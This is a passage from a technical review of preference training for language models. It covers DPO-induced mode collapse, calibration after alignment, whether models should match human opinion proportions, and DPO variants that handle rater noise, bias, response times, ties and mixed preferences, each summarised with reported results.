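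Success with such prompts shows that the model can still produce the alternatives, but not what made them rare. A list of ten names is one answer, so a model could give the same list every time and still name ten people.

Models also collapse on tasks without raters, so raters' tastes can't be the whole explanation. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama chat model to invent people's first names, birthplaces and jobs in a fixed format. Before any further training, it chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. The researchers then trained the model using DPO, with correctly formatted replies as the preferred examples and badly formatted ones as the rejected examples. All correct replies had the same reward, so the optimum would have left their relative probabilities unchanged, but DPO made the replies less varied.

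Diversity fell more when the training pairs came from the model's own latest outputs. In that setting, when the outputs become less varied, so does the next round of training data. Lanchantin and colleagues countered this by choosing rare but good answers as winners and common ones as losers. The people the model invented were then up to 45.6% more diverse than under DPO trained on the model's latest outputs.

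#### Rewards that favour whatever is already common

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the way training updates work. If a policy assigns a separate score to each outcome and follows the exact gradient of expected reward, then

rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j,

where p is an outcome's probability and a is how far its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose outcomes A and B both earn 1 and have probabilities of 50% and 30%, while a third outcome earns nothing. The average reward is 0.8, so a is 0.2 for both A and B. The push towards A is 0.10 and the push towards B is 0.06, so A pulls ahead although B is just as good. The drift slows as the bad outcome disappears, because a shrinks towards zero.

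One experiment used a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The algorithm, GRPO with an entropy bonus, reached both destinations early in training but eventually went almost only to the first. Failure to explore therefore can't explain the result. The ideal maximum-entropy policy can't explain it either, because it would use all 42 paths equally and reach the first destination only 83% of the time.

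Sinha and colleagues also claim that KL penalties only delay collapse. This doesn't follow from their equation, which describes expected reward without a penalty. With a fixed penalty, the objective has a single optimum that preserves the 4 to 1 ratio, so the penalty changes where exact training would end as well as how fast it gets there.

Their solution divides each reward by how often its outcome occurs, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. On a benchmark that asks for all valid hypotheses, this raised the share of hypotheses recovered from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% for Boolean programs. The method suits rewards with a meaningful zero, such as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. It doesn't suit rewards inferred from comparisons, because those rewards have no meaningful zero. Two answers with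 rewards of 2 and 1 would get shares of 67% and 33%, but adding 100 to both rewards would make the shares nearly equal.

#### Limits of the model and of training

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that collapse can occur because the model can't represent the ideal policy. His toy model writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and gets a reward of 1 if the first and last match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences qualify. As λ approaches zero, the best unrestricted policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for those nine and has an entropy of about 2.0. But the toy model's last symbol can depend only on the second, so the model can't produce all nine without also producing sequences that don't qualify.

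| λ | Result of training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 has 37%; the rest is spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 000, 111 and 222 together have 97% |
| 0.1 | 000 has 97% |
| 0.01 | 000 has 99.6% |

The restriction explains only part of this collapse. The toy model can represent a policy that repeats its first symbol, producing 000, 111 or 222. This policy always earns the reward and can also stay closer to the reference than one that always produces 000, so it scores higher on the penalised objective. The narrowing from three sequences to one must therefore come from training that failed to reach the optimum. Dymetman also found that a model able to represent the ideal policy collapsed when λ was small.

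GX-Chen and colleagues' test with "1" and "2" supports the same conclusion. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the best policy would have kept the original model's ratio between them. The runs that collapsed to one number therefore lost more variety than their objective required, unless the original model almost never wrote one of the numbers.

#### Causes outside preference training

Some loss of variety has nothing to do with preferences. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's turn from the model's in a chat make answers more alike, even at a high sampling temperature. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) review research showing that some model families lose most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO.

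Their own experiments show that language models don't inherently lack variety. The measure was the rate at which two answers from a model agree, divided by the rate at which two people's answers agree, so a ratio above 1 means too little variety. On questions from three large social surveys, three of four chat models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough supervised fine-tuning on people's answers, all four had ratios close to 1. On programming problems, some models started out too varied, and fine-tuning moved the ratio towards 1 from both above and below.

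### Calibration before and after preference training

Researchers usually test a language model's calibration with multiple-choice questions, comparing the probability of the model's most probable answer letter with how often that letter is correct. The calibration error is the average gap between the two.

Slocum and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, because they started every version from the same model and changed only the preference training. DPO raised calibration error on two benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Increasing the entropy weight reduced the error, eventually to below the starting model's level, while accuracy stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the weak entropy term contributes to overconfidence.

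Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured the calibration error in four public chat models and tried two remedies. The first divides all the model's scores by a single fitted temperature, and the second trains the model further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Calibration error | With a fitted temperature | After further training |
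|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| OLMo 2-7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% |

If preference training had only raised the original probabilities to some power, a single temperature could restore them. Fitting a temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the error, so this kind of sharpening may account for much of the problem but not all of it. Further training did better than this on the same questions, but on a benchmark from another source it clearly beat the fitted temperature for only two of the four models.

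The table can't show how common the problem is, because Xiao and colleagues chose these models for their poor calibration. They found that Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated. They also list Vicuna as trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its developers used only supervised fine-tuning on conversations. Its error of 14% therefore suggests that a chat model can become overconfident without preference training.

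Some overconfidence would arise even if every rater rewarded only correct answers. Suppose a model accurately gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. At λ = 0.1, the best policy chooses A 99.2% of the time. That is a sensible way to pick an answer, but users can no longer read the chance that A is right from the model's probability. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes a related argument about DPO, which fits the probability that people prefer one answer to another, not the probability that an answer is correct.

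### Should a model match human proportions?

When a model can't tell which users want which answer, it satisfies the most users by always giving the most popular answer, not by matching human proportions. If 80% of users want answer A and 20% want B, always giving A satisfies 80% of them. Giving A to a random 80% and B to the rest satisfies only 68% on average (0.8² + 0.2²).

The argument that a model should give opinions in proportion to how many people hold them depends on the combined effect of many conversations. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the rest choose education, a basic income or lower taxes on the wealthy. If the survey shares follow the Boltzmann rule and the reference model favours none of the options, the best policy at λ = 0.1 recommends a higher minimum wage more than 99.99%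 of the time. If millions of people consult such a system, it could make that opinion seem more widely shared than it is.

The same issue arises in word choice, where the stakes are lower. If 55% of raters prefer one of two synonyms, the best policy uses that word 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost always at β = 0.01. Slocum and colleagues link this to the sudden spread in academic papers of words that ChatGPT uses unusually often.

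Sharpening helps when raters disagree because some of them make mistakes. Suppose each rater has an 80% chance of recognising the correct solution to a sum. A model that matched their choices would give the wrong solution one time in five. Raising the odds to the tenth power, as β = 0.1 does, treats those choices as if ten independent raters had all agreed. Such agreement would be strong evidence that a solution is correct, but if the raters differ in taste, it would show only that the majority view is popular. Slocum and colleagues suggest that rater error may partly explain why quality fell at high entropy weights.

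A comparison dataset with one label per pair can't distinguish mistakes from minority opinions, and the same λ applies to both. Lowering λ to suppress arithmetic mistakes therefore also suppresses minority opinions.

Some tasks need a target other than the majority's favourite answer or the proportions in which people choose answers. Lanchantin and colleagues want equally good answers to be equally likely, and MARA gives equal probability to every answer above its threshold. This works well for story ideas, where a reader who prefers one may still want to see the others. It would work badly for a medical question if the threshold let through answers that were merely acceptable.

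A model can also convey disagreement by reporting how preferences divide, instead of choosing its answers at random. Xiao and colleagues, in their paper on preference collapse, describe a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish to its menu, and argue that the split in customers' preferences matters. If 80% want the meat dish, an answer that includes this figure is useful in every conversation. A model that recommends the vegan dish one time in five matches the proportions, but the chain can't learn them from any single reply.

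## Can the objectives be changed to fit human choices better?

Soft Preference Learning and MARA change the policy that training aims for but keep the same model of how people choose. Other variants of DPO keep the KL penalty but drop the assumption that every rater chooses by the same logistic rule with the same noise. Researchers have tested most of these variants on labels produced by a program or a language model. Such tests can show that a variant works when its assumptions hold, but not that people behave as it assumes.

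### A temperature for each comparison

A single noise scale gives too much weight to qualities that people judge easily. In the earlier example, equal reward gaps in style and accuracy produced majorities of 88% and 62%, so the target margins for DPO at β = 0.1 are 20 and 5. If λ is 0.1 and an engineer knows that the noise scales are 0.5 for style and 2 for accuracy, they can set β to 0.2 for style and 0.05 for accuracy, which makes both target margins 10.

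One label per pair doesn't reveal the noise scale, so it has to come from somewhere else. *β-DPO* (2024) uses the model in training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the formula as

β_batch = β₀ × [1 + a × (M − M₀)],

where M is the average difference in implied reward between the chosen and rejected answers in a batch, M₀ is a threshold and a sets the sensitivity. A batch gets a larger β if the model already agrees strongly with its labels. Strong agreement may mean that the pairs are easy, but it may also mean that the model has picked up the raters' biases. All pairs in a batch share one β, so the method can't separate style from accuracy within a batch.

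He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, have language models examine every pair before training. The models rate the size of the difference between the answers and their confidence that the label is right, both from 0 to 1. Then

β_i = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence.

Confidence is a reasonable guide to noise, but the size of the gap is not, because under the logistic rule a large gap already makes choices more reliable without any change in s. A larger β is meant to enforce important labels more strongly, but it does so only at first. When the margin is zero, a pair with β = 0.3 has ten times the pull of a pair with β = 0.03. When both pairs reach a margin of 20, the pull of the pair with β = 0.3 is about 14 times weaker than that of the other.

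The test used 59,960 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose scores come from language models. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. The default setting combines three annotator models and three prompts.

| Model | DPO, best of three β values | Random β for each pair | SP²DPO, default | SP²DPO, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | 6.02 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
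| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08 | 39.35 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.57 | – | – | 31.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80 | 32.02 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

The best setting beat DPO on two of the four models, but He and colleagues chose it by benchmark score from at least nine combinations of annotator and prompt. They tried only three values of β for DPO, none below 0.1. The default setting never beat DPO, but it did beat random values of β, so the annotators' ratings probably contain some useful information.

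#### Discounting suspected biases

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, address systematic errors. When people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate called Linda, for instance, most think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. A language model estimates the probability D that the answer a rater chose reflects such a bias, and the reward model then uses

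1/s = logistic(k × (θ − D)),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply the coefficient falls around it.

The experiments used two sets of multiple-choice questions with known unbiased answers, BRU (205 questions) and CogBias (about 29,000). The biased labels were simulated, and in the main test the biased answer won three times as often as the unbiased one. The table shows how often the trained models gave the unbiased answer on CogBias. The starting model did so 42.4% of the time.

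| Biased labels for each unbiased label | Fixed 1/s = 1 | Adjusted 1/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, the adjusted method scored 49.2% and the fixed one about 10%, though the test set had only 21 questions.

The method can overturn a majority because 1/s depends on which answer the rater chose. If both answers had the same 1/s, the fit would favour the majority's choice. Suppose three raters choose the biased answer, with 1/s = 0.1, and one chooses the correct answer, with 1/s = 0.9. The best fit puts the correct answer ahead by 1.7. At that gap, the formula gives the biased choice a probability of 46% and the correct choice 82%. Because these add up to more than 100%, the formula is weighting each label by a language model's assessment of it rather than modelling how people choose.

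The results depend heavily on how well the language model detects bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the model detected best, and by at most one point for the four types on which it was close to chance. Horter and colleagues also used 20 examples of each type with known answers to find where the model was systematically wrong, and reversed its outputs there. They compared their method with fixed and random values of 1/s. It would also be useful to compare it with dropping the suspect labels, because that would show whether adjusting the temperature works any better.

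### Signals that reveal the strength of a preference

#### Response times

People tend to answer faster when one option is clearly better. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model described earlier, with a drift equal to the reward gap v, thresholds at +½ and −½, and a variance of 1. Choices then follow the logistic rule at s = 1, and the average decision time is tanh(v/2)/(2v).

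| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

Choices are almost the same for a gap of 10 as for a gap of 5, but the response time is half as long. Dividing the average end point by the average response time gives v exactly. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) builds a more general estimator around the same ratio, and points out that researchers can recover response times from the time stamps in many existing experiments.

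Response times may also help when raters differ. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes that each rater follows a drift-diffusion model with their own drift, and aims to estimate the average drift. Simply pooling the data doesn't work. In the college-admissions example, information about grants was worth 10 to one user in five and −1 to the others, an average of 1.2. Dividing the pooled end point by the pooled time gives −0.44, because the users who care most answer fastest and so contribute little to the total time. Calculating the ratio for each user and then averaging gives 1.2, but requires many answers from each user.

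*ResponseRank* (2025) also treats faster answers as a sign of stronger preference. This assumption is easier to defend for the short video clips that Christiano's contractors judged in a few seconds than for long texts. Someone comparing two essays spends most of the time reading, and a very quick answer may mean they didn't read them.

#### Ratings and comparisons of preferences

Raters can also say how strongly they prefer an answer. An engineer can turn the rating into a required margin m by changing the DPO loss to −log logistic(βΔ − m). Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, argue that such ratings are poorly calibrated, since people who agree about which answer is better may still give inconsistent scores. They propose asking which of two preferences is stronger, and using the loss

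−log logistic(βΔ_strong − βΔ_weak).

The method limits the weaker preference's margin to a fixed range and treats it as a constant in each update, because training could otherwise lower the loss by reversing that preference.

In the most realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared preferences drawn from 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. A separate reward model scored the new method's answers higher than ordinary DPO's 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% when the margins came from UltraFeedback's scores. On AlpacaEval 2, the new method scored 11.1% and the version using UltraFeedback's scores 10.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Both did better than ordinary DPO, which scored 7.7%. All the labels came from language models, so the test doesn't show that people find it easier to compare two preferences than to rate one.

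### Labels that are simply wrong

Sometimes a rater clicks the wrong button. If a share p of raters truly prefer A and each label has a probability ε of being flipped, the recorded share is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

With p = 90% and ε = 20%, only 74% of the labels favour A.

Two corrections use the same ε but change the DPO loss in opposite directions. Let ℓ be the DPO loss for the recorded label and ℓ′ the loss with the two answers swapped.

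- **Label smoothing**, as in conservative DPO: (1 − ε)ℓ + εℓ′
- **Robust DPO**, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024: [(1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′]/(1 − 2ε)

Robust DPO's loss is unbiased, meaning its average over random flips equals the loss on the true label. This average is the loss for a correct label, weighted by 1 − ε, plus the loss for a flipped one, weighted by ε. The terms for the wrong answer cancel, and the terms for the right answer have a total weight of [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1.

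In the example, robust DPO recovers the true 90%, while ordinary DPO fits the recorded 74% and label smoothing lowers the estimate to 64%. But when a pair has only one label, smoothing still limits the margin, whereas robust DPO's loss keeps falling without limit as the margin grows.

Qu and colleagues compared these methods on human judgements of summaries and chatbot answers, after randomly flipping some labels. GPT-5.1 judged the resulting models against ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points.

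| Method | Summaries, 20% flipped | Summaries, 40% flipped | Chat, 20% flipped | Chat, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | −22 | −15 | −21 | −9 |
| IPO | −42 | −13 | −34 | −11 |
| Robust DPO | +33 | +41 | +25 | +22 |
| Dr.DPO | +44 | +37 | +40 | +24 |
| Fixed weights | +44 | +37 | +45 | +20 |
| Learned weights | +48 | +50 | +45 | +24 |

Dr.DPO uses ideas from distributionally robust optimisation, which guards against data that differ from what the engineer expected. The fixed-weight rule multiplies each pair's loss by the probability the current model gives to the recorded choice. It did almost as well as the learned weights in three of the four columns.

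The experiment suits robust DPO because random flips are the errors it corrects. Human labeling mistakes are more likely on difficult pairs, and some are biased in one direction. The lowest rate of added flips was 20%, so the results also don't show whether any of these methods would help on the original human labels.

### Other rules of choice

#### Ties and abstentions

To give ties a probability, the Rao-Kupper model adds a threshold α to the logistic rule, so that

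P(A over B) = logistic(gap − α),

with s = 1 and the remaining probability going to a tie. At α = log 3, two equally good answers tie half the time.

If raters who see a tie must choose and pick at random, the ordinary logistic fit underestimates the gaps in reward between answers. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the size of the error. At α = log 3, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.77 and a true gap of 3 as 2.54, and the shortfall never exceeds a quarter of the true gap. The order of the answers stays the same. They had no human data with ties, so they used language models to label ties.

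Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, made new versions of the DPO loss using the Rao-Kupper model and a similar model by Davidson. Adding tied pairs to the training data made ordinary DPO worse at translation and summarisation. The new versions trained with ties did about as well as ordinary DPO trained without them, and stayed closer to the reference model. People didn't label these ties either. For translation, they chose the two outputs with the closest scores on an automatic measure, and for summaries, the pair that a DPO-trained model separated least.

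Someone may also decline to choose because the options are hard to compare, like the person weighing democracy against financial security. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, allow for this with

P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)), where F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1.

F is any increasing function, u is the value of an answer, and the remaining probability is the chance of abstaining. That chance depends only on the difference in value between the two answers, so the model can't represent someone who abstains when choosing between democracy and security but readily chooses between two drafts that are equally far apart in value. It also rules out cyclic preferences, because each answer still has a single value.

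Their main theorem shows that any increasing loss function is compatible with any choice model of this kind, and they conclude that designers can ignore the choice model. That conclusion is too strong if the size of the rewards matters. When raters follow Thurstone's normal curve, a true reward gap of 5 produces about one error in 1,000. Fitting the logistic loss to that error rate gives a gap of 6.9.

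#### Gains and losses

KTO borrows from prospect theory the idea that people judge outcomes relative to a reference point. It learns from single answers marked good or bad. Let r be the log-ratio log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] for an answer, and z the policy's current KL divergence from the reference. The losses are

good answer: w₊ × [1 − logistic(β(r − z))]

bad answer: w₋ × [1 − logistic(β(z − r))].

Setting w₋ above w₊ weights losses more heavily than gains. The analogy with human psychology is loose, because the reference point z is a property of the model that the rater never sees. KTO beat DPO in tests by Kim's team, but the tests used synthetic labels and AI judges. KTO's main practical advantage may be that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easier to collect than comparisons.

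#### Cycles

To represent cycles, a model has to give each answer more than one number. The approach in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* gives each answer a vector. With two numbers per answer, the rule is

P(A over B) = logistic(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

If three answers are represented by vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, they form a cycle in which each answer beats the next 70% of the time. No answer is best, so training needs a new target, such as a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. The case for the extra complexity is weak so far, because there is little evidence that human raters' preferences form cycles.

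### Raters who want different things

A mixture model gives each type of rater its own rewards:

P(A over B) = Σ_k w_k × logistic(gap_k/s_k),

where w_k is the share of raters of type k. A small example shows why anonymous pairs can't reveal these types. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A-B-C and the other half C-B-A. Every pair splits 50–50. The same is true if half rank them A-C-B and half B-C-A, or if everyone tosses a coin. Yet B is the compromise in the first population and C in the second.

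Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by giving their model the missing information. In Group Distributional Preference Optimization, the model first generates a position, such as strong agreement, and then an answer that expresses it. One part of the loss trains the model to produce positions in proportion to their known shares in the population. The other applies DPO to answers conditional on a position, so the preferences of people with different views no longer conflict in training.

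They tested this on dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote from survey answers in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and on Amazon film reviews, where the star rating served as the position. During training, DPO moved the model's mix of positions further from the target, while the new method moved it closer. The surveys and reviews came from people, but the researchers constructed the preference pairs. Applying the method elsewhere requires knowing which position each answer expresses and how common that position is.

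### When a simpler model is good enough

There is a good case for keeping the ordinary logistic rule. Using the wrong noise curve or making raters choose between tied answers distorts the estimated gaps between answers but preserves their ranking. That is enough if the aim is to pick the better answer. Richer models also need response times, ties or rater identities, which few projects record. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 even discarded pairs of similar quality before running DPO.

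Predicting preferences better doesn't guarantee better answers, either. Chittepu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. One made each preference the stronger of a pair equally often, and the other drew pairs at random.

| Sampling | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Equal representation | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Random | 71.1% | 62.4% |

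Equal representation improved accuracy on weak preferences but reduced it on strong ones. A model that misjudges many near-ties but gets the clear cases right may be more useful than one with higher overall accuracy.

The simple model is harder to defend when its errors change how it ranks the answers. Such errors can occur when noise differs between qualities such as style and accuracy, when most raters share a bias, or when a minority cares much more than the majority. The head-to-head tests by He, Chittepu, Qu and their colleagues don't show how often these errors matter in practice, because language models or reward models, not people, judged the final answers.
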